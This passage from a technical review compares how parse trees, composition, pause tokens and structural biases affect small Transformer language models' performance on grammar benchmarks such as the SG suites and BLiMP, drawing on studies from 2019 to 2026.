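### Why the masks and the scaffold added less

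Qian and colleagues found no consistent benefit from the masks. PLM-mask scored 2.5 points higher than the PLM on the SG suites, which is less than one item per suite, and 0.2 points higher on BLiMP-10%. With three runs of each model, neither difference is convincing. Most of the improvement over the plain Transformer came from training on the action sequences without changing attention.

The 2021 comparison is useful because it separates the effects of action sequences and specialised attention, though only for one simple kind of mask. Later studies have often combined the two, and *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to tell which of them helps.

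The scaffold did slightly better than the plain Transformer but did not match the best PLM results. The team suspects that the list of 3,756 step groups held it back. The second output treats "close a phrase, open a verb phrase" and "close two phrases, open a verb phrase" as unrelated, so what it learns about one does not automatically carry over to the other. A PLM builds both from the same few steps, so it may generalise more easily. The team did not test this explanation, but suggested that splitting the groups into their parts might improve the scaffold.

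There are other possible reasons. A PLM can use its partial tree directly whenever it predicts a word, while a scaffold model has to encode any information about the tree in its internal vectors. The PLM also uses more computation at test time, because it considers several parses of each sentence. An experiment that changed only the list of step groups would not rule out either reason.

### Which parts of grammar improved?

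The results differed greatly between phenomena, which the averages don't show. On both benchmarks, the PLM designs improved subject–verb agreement and the licensing of negative polarity items such as "ever" and "any". They also helped with garden-path sentences. The gain on negative polarity fits the 2019 results for "ever". It is more surprising given the 2020 study, where the choice of architecture made little difference on a group of tests covering both negative polarity and reflexive pronouns.

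Training on trees seemed to slightly hurt performance on the tests of "gross syntactic state", which measure whether a model predicts the large parts of a sentence that are still to come, such as the main clause after "After the minister praised the building". This is surprising because a tree represents the unfinished sentence explicitly, and the RNNG had done well on a similar test in the 2019 companion study.

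The RNNG again did clearly better than the PLMs on these tests in the 2021 comparison. Without the licensing suites, where it scored very poorly, its overall result was close to the PLM's. It may have done better on these tests because composition, which neither PLM design has, helps a model keep track of unfinished clauses. But the RNNG, unlike the PLMs, is also recurrent, and it has a different vocabulary, so the comparison cannot show which difference is the cause.

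The other weak area was binding, the rules for which noun a pronoun can refer to. In "Carlos said that Lori helped him", for example, "himself" would be wrong because it would have to refer to Lori. The PLM designs again appeared to do worse than all the other models. The position of the two names in the tree matters here, but a model also needs information about gender to detect that "Lori" and "himself" do not match, and the phrase labels don't include it.

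All of these results come from English models trained on a single newspaper. Overall, the models' accuracy rose when the training corpus grew from 14 to 46 million tokens, so they could still learn from more text. Qian and colleagues left open whether a PLM trained on more parsed text would catch up with the pretrained GPT-2.

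## Does the benefit hold with better designs, stricter controls and more data?

Parse trees still clearly help small Transformers learn grammar, but the benefit shrank to about 2 points in the largest test so far. That test, from October 2026, used models with 1 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens of text. Its best tree model did no better on general tasks, such as answering questions, than a model with meaningless filler tokens in place of trees. Composition, which Wilcox and colleagues credited in 2020 for the RNNG's advantage, has added only a few points in most comparisons and can make a model worse at handling long texts.

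### Composition through the attention mask

In PLM-mask, the 2021 design with restricted attention, most heads could still attend to every word of a finished phrase. *Transformer Grammars*, published in 2022 by a team at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, introduced a model that restricts every head, so it can later use information from a finished phrase only through a single vector.

The team did this by putting each closing bracket into the sequence twice:

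(S (NP The birds NP) NP) (VP sing VP) VP) S) S)

At the first "NP)", the model can attend only to the noun phrase, so the vector it computes represents the whole phrase. At the second "NP)", it attends to everything still on the stack (open brackets, words of unfinished phrases and one vector for each finished phrase) and predicts the next step. When it predicts "sing", it can no longer attend to "The" or "birds", only to the vector that represents both. The RNNG composes phrases similarly, but one step at a time. Here the team could work out all the masks from the trees in advance, so the model trains in parallel like any other Transformer.

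The team trained 100 copies of each of three models, all with 252 million parameters, on about 40 million words from the *Wall Street Journal* articles that Qian and colleagues had used.

| Model | SG score | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 69.5 | 31.2 | 23.1 |
| Trees, no composition | 80.2 | 29.8 | 22.1 |
| Trees with composition | 82.5 | 30.3 | 26.3 |

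Trees alone raised the SG score by 10.7 points, and composition added 2.3. With 100 runs of each model, the smaller difference is statistically reliable, but it came almost entirely from the licensing tests, which cover words like "ever" and "themselves". Both tree models beat Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 79.7. PLM-mask had scored 74.8, but it was a smaller model, so composition cannot fully explain why it scored lower.

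Composition made the model much worse at predicting whole documents. The composing model keeps only one vector for each earlier sentence. Compared with the other tree model, it did especially badly on rare words and on words that had last appeared in an earlier sentence. News stories often repeat names, and a model that cannot look back at a name will have trouble copying it. Both tree models' perplexities are upper bounds, but the team estimated them in the same way, so the approximation is unlikely to explain the gap between 26.3 and 22.1.

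The results also help explain why trees seemed to hurt performance slightly in 2021 on tests of whether a model recognizes that a main clause is still to come. The words-only model scored nearly 100% on these tests. The team points out that a word like "after" already signals that a main clause must follow, so a model can learn this without trees.

The same comparison casts doubt on the RNNG's poor results in 2021. Hiroshi Noji and Yohei Oseki's faster version of the RNNG scored 81.4 on the SG suites, about the same as the new tree models. It apparently learned from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, at least twice as much text as the RNNG in the 2021 comparison. The score therefore shows that a recurrent model with composition can do well on these tests, but it doesn't show that the model would have done well with the 2021 corpus.

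### Which designs benefit from composition?

Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, built sixteen composing models from four two-way choices:

- Trees can keep their original shape or become binary, with exactly two parts in every phrase.
- The model can open a phrase before producing its words (top-down) or only close it afterwards (bottom-up).
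- The Transformer can do the composing itself or leave it to a small separate network.
- Later steps can either still see the words inside a finished phrase or not.

All the models were about the size of GPT-2 small and trained on the same newspaper collection.

| Model | SG score |
|---|---|
| Words only | 64.1 |
| Original trees, no composition | 73.1 |
| Binary bottom-up trees, no composition | 78.6 |
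| Design closest to *Transformer Grammars* | 75.6 |
| Best composing design (binary, bottom-up, separate network, words hidden) | 82.4 |
| Separate network with original trees (four designs) | 40.8 to 51.9 |

One composing model with binary bottom-up trees scored 82.4, compared with 73.1 for a model with neither composition nor binary trees. More than half of the difference comes from the shape of the trees, since a model with binary trees but no composition scored 78.6. The other three composing models with binary bottom-up trees scored between 77.5 and 80.1, so composition sometimes added nothing. With original trees, the design closest to *Transformer Grammars* gained 2.5 points from composition, almost exactly what the DeepMind team had found.

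Composition can also hurt performance, as the four designs that used a separate network on original trees did much worse than a model with no trees. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the small network could not handle phrases with varying numbers of parts. One of the four closely resembles the model in *Composition, Attention, or Both?*, although that model composed phrases with an LSTM instead of a small Transformer.

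Of the ten models the team tested on summarising news articles, the one with the best grammar score wrote the worst summaries. Its average score for overlap with human summaries was 16.0, against 18.8 for the words-only model and 20.9 for the model with original trees but no composition. The main cause seems to be hiding the words of finished phrases, because every design that hid them summarised worse than its counterpart that did not.

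The ShanghaiTech University group that ran the 2025 study tested composition again in 2026, in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*. At 100 million parameters, the *Transformer Grammars* design scored about 2 points lower than plain trees on the SG suites and about 2 points higher on BLiMP. Plain trees, as in the 2021 PLM, have therefore been hard to improve on.

### Is it the trees or the extra computation?

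Brackets make a sequence longer, and every extra token gives the model another round of computation before the next word. Trees might therefore help even if their content did not matter.

To test whether the structure of the trees matters, the DeepMind team trained models on wrong trees. They kept the words in order but reversed the tree structure, or made every tree branch to the left or to the right. The composing model's SG score fell from 82.5 to between 52 and 57, far below the words-only model's score. The other tree model also fell below the words-only model, and Zhao and colleagues got the same result with left- and right-branching trees. So the structure matters a great deal. But a wrong tree may mislead a model, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain from correct trees comes from extra computation.

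Pause tokens are a fairer control because they also lengthen the text. The ShanghaiTech group inserted the same meaningless symbol once or twice after every token, which makes the text two or three times as long. Adding trees makes it about 2.4 times as long.

| Parameters | Benchmark | Words only | One pause | Two pauses | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | SG | 69.8 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 81.4 |
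| 100 million | BLiMP | 70.8 | 70.9 | 72.6 | 81.0 |
| 500 million | SG | 80.9 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 83.4 |
| 500 million | BLiMP | 72.3 | 70.9 | 72.7 | 82.8 |
| 1 billion | SG | 88.0 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 90.0 |
| 1 billion | BLiMP | 79.7 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 81.8 |

In the smallest models, pauses alone produced 5 to 7 of the 11.6 points that trees added on the SG suites. Qian and colleagues did not include a pause control in 2021, so some of the gain they credited to trees may have come from longer sequences. But on BLiMP, pauses barely changed the scores of models this size, while trees added 10 points. In the larger models, pauses lowered the SG score, so extra computation is not a reliable substitute for trees on grammar tests.

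### What happens with more parameters and more text?

At 1 billion parameters, trees added only 1.9 points on the SG suites and 2.1 on BLiMP. This suggests that a large model with enough text learns most of this grammar without them.

That may be right, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because the amount and type of training text changed along with model size. The 100-million-parameter models were trained on about 10 billion tokens of BBC news articles, many of them repeated. The 500-million-parameter models used a cleaned version with 0.8 billion tokens, and the largest models used about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The largest models also split words into pieces differently. The advantage also shrank at different model sizes on the two benchmarks. At 500 million parameters, it had fallen to 2.6 points on the SG suites but was still above 10 on BLiMP.

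The SG differences are also small compared with the variation between training runs. The group trained each model only once. Over the DeepMind team's 100 runs, SG scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points, enough for a gap of 1.9 to arise by chance. Zhao and colleagues found much less variation, 0.3 points, but over only three runs of one design. The results can also be unstable. In an earlier set of 500-million-parameter models, trained on the uncleaned BBC articles, trees lowered the SG score from 71.1 to 63.1, even though they raised the BLiMP score from 64.7 to 76.1.

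The kinds of grammar that benefited from trees also changed with model size. At 500 million parameters, trees raised accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 10.5 points, in line with the 2021 results. At 1 billion, the tree model was slightly worse than the words-only model on agreement and on long-distance dependencies, which include the filler–gap sentences that started this line of research. Its remaining advantage came mainly from garden-path sentences, clauses nested inside other clauses, and licensing.

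On eleven general tasks, such as answering science questions and choosing a sensible ending to a story, a different tree model had the highest average, 55.9%, against 53.2% for words only. It closes each phrase twice, as in *Transformer Grammars*, but has ordinary attention. The model with two pauses, whose sequences are almost as long, averaged 55.8%. The tree model did significantly better on one task and significantly worse on another, with no clear difference on the other nine. The model with the best grammar scores averaged only 53.6%, below the 55.2% of the model with one pause.

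### Where do the trees come from at test time?

A tree model can find its own candidate trees with beam search, as in the 2019 and 2021 studies, or take them from a separate parser. The DeepMind team used trees from a separate parser for the SG suites. The ShanghaiTech group used beam search for the SG suites, but for BLiMP it took up to 300 trees per sentence from a separate parser.

The language model still assigns the probabilities, so the proposed trees don't decide the answer, but they could help in two ways. The parser has learned from hand-annotated trees and may offer a good analysis that the model would have missed. It may also handle ungrammatical sentences badly, in which case the proposed trees would leave out more of the ungrammatical sentence's probability and the grammatical one would score higher more often.

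This probably explains little of the benefit on the SG suites. Zhao and colleagues had their models find their own trees, and trees without composition still added 9.0 points, compared with 10.7 in the DeepMind study.

The concern is more serious for BLiMP. Qian and colleagues tested the PLM on a tenth of the benchmark using beam search, and it gained only about 4 points, while the ShanghaiTech models gained 10 with proposed trees. The two studies differ in many other ways, and proposed trees brought a gain of only 2 points at 1 billion parameters, so the parser does not guarantee a large advantage. Scoring the same models on BLiMP with both beam search and proposed trees would settle the question, but the group did not report this.

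On the general tasks, the parser also analysed every question and every possible answer for the tree models. The models with pauses did not have this help, but they matched the best of the tree models.

### Other ways to add structure

Generating brackets is slow. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a tree model took 51 milliseconds to generate each token and a words-only model took 6. *GiLT* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids bracket tokens by using dependency graphs, which link words directly to each other instead of grouping them into phrases. As the model produces each word, it predicts the word's links to earlier words, and the resulting graph adjusts how much attention each earlier word receives.

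Graphs that encode relations of meaning, such as who does what to whom, raised the SG score from 72.1 to 79.7 and barely changed perplexity. With ordinary syntactic dependency trees the score reached only 72.3, so the gain depended on the kind of structure. The gain on a tenth of BLiMP was also small, from 75.1 to 75.7.

Huang and colleagues then added the graphs to a pretrained GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and trained it further on *Wall Street Journal* text. GPT-2 scored 79.4 on the SG suites before the extra training, 84.6 after it without the graphs, and 85.5 after it with them. The newspaper text therefore added more than 5 points and the graphs less than one. The GPT-2 in the 2021 comparison had no such extra training and would probably have scored higher with it.

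Another option is to give a model the means to build structure but no trees to learn from. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, added a stack to a Transformer and let it learn how to use the stack from plain sentences. One task was to turn statements into questions. In training, the main auxiliary verb always came first, so the model could learn to move either the main auxiliary or the first one. The two rules gave different questions for the test sentences. For "my raven that doesn't sleep does change", the correct question starts with "does", but moving the first auxiliary would put "doesn't" at the start.

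The best model gave the fully correct question an average probability of 32%, whereas earlier models without trees had typically scored 0%. This is good evidence that a stack can bias a model towards rules based on structure. But the sentences came from a small artificial grammar, and the same model still favoured the simpler rule on a task that required changing verb tense.

Models that learn their own trees may also learn different ones each time they are trained. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, trained three such designs on about 100 million tokens of English. When they retrained the models on the same text from a new random start, all three produced noticeably different trees. None of the three did best on every measure.

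Ethan Wilcox, first author of the 2019 and 2020 papers, has since helped test structural guidance on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) studied four kinds of grammar, including question formation, islands and the binding of words like "herself". Some linguists believe children could not learn these from what they hear without an inborn bias. Ordinary Transformers trained on only 10 million words scored above chance on all four, even when the team removed sentences that directly demonstrate the rules, though sometimes only slightly (53% on binding).

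The team then tried three biases on the same amount of text. They trained one model's attention to follow the distances between words in a parse tree, trained another first on nested brackets, and made a third favour recent words early in training. These biases substantially improved scores on broad grammar tests but did not consistently help with the four targeted kinds of grammar. A higher average on a benchmark like BLiMP is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved at learning rules it sees few direct examples of.
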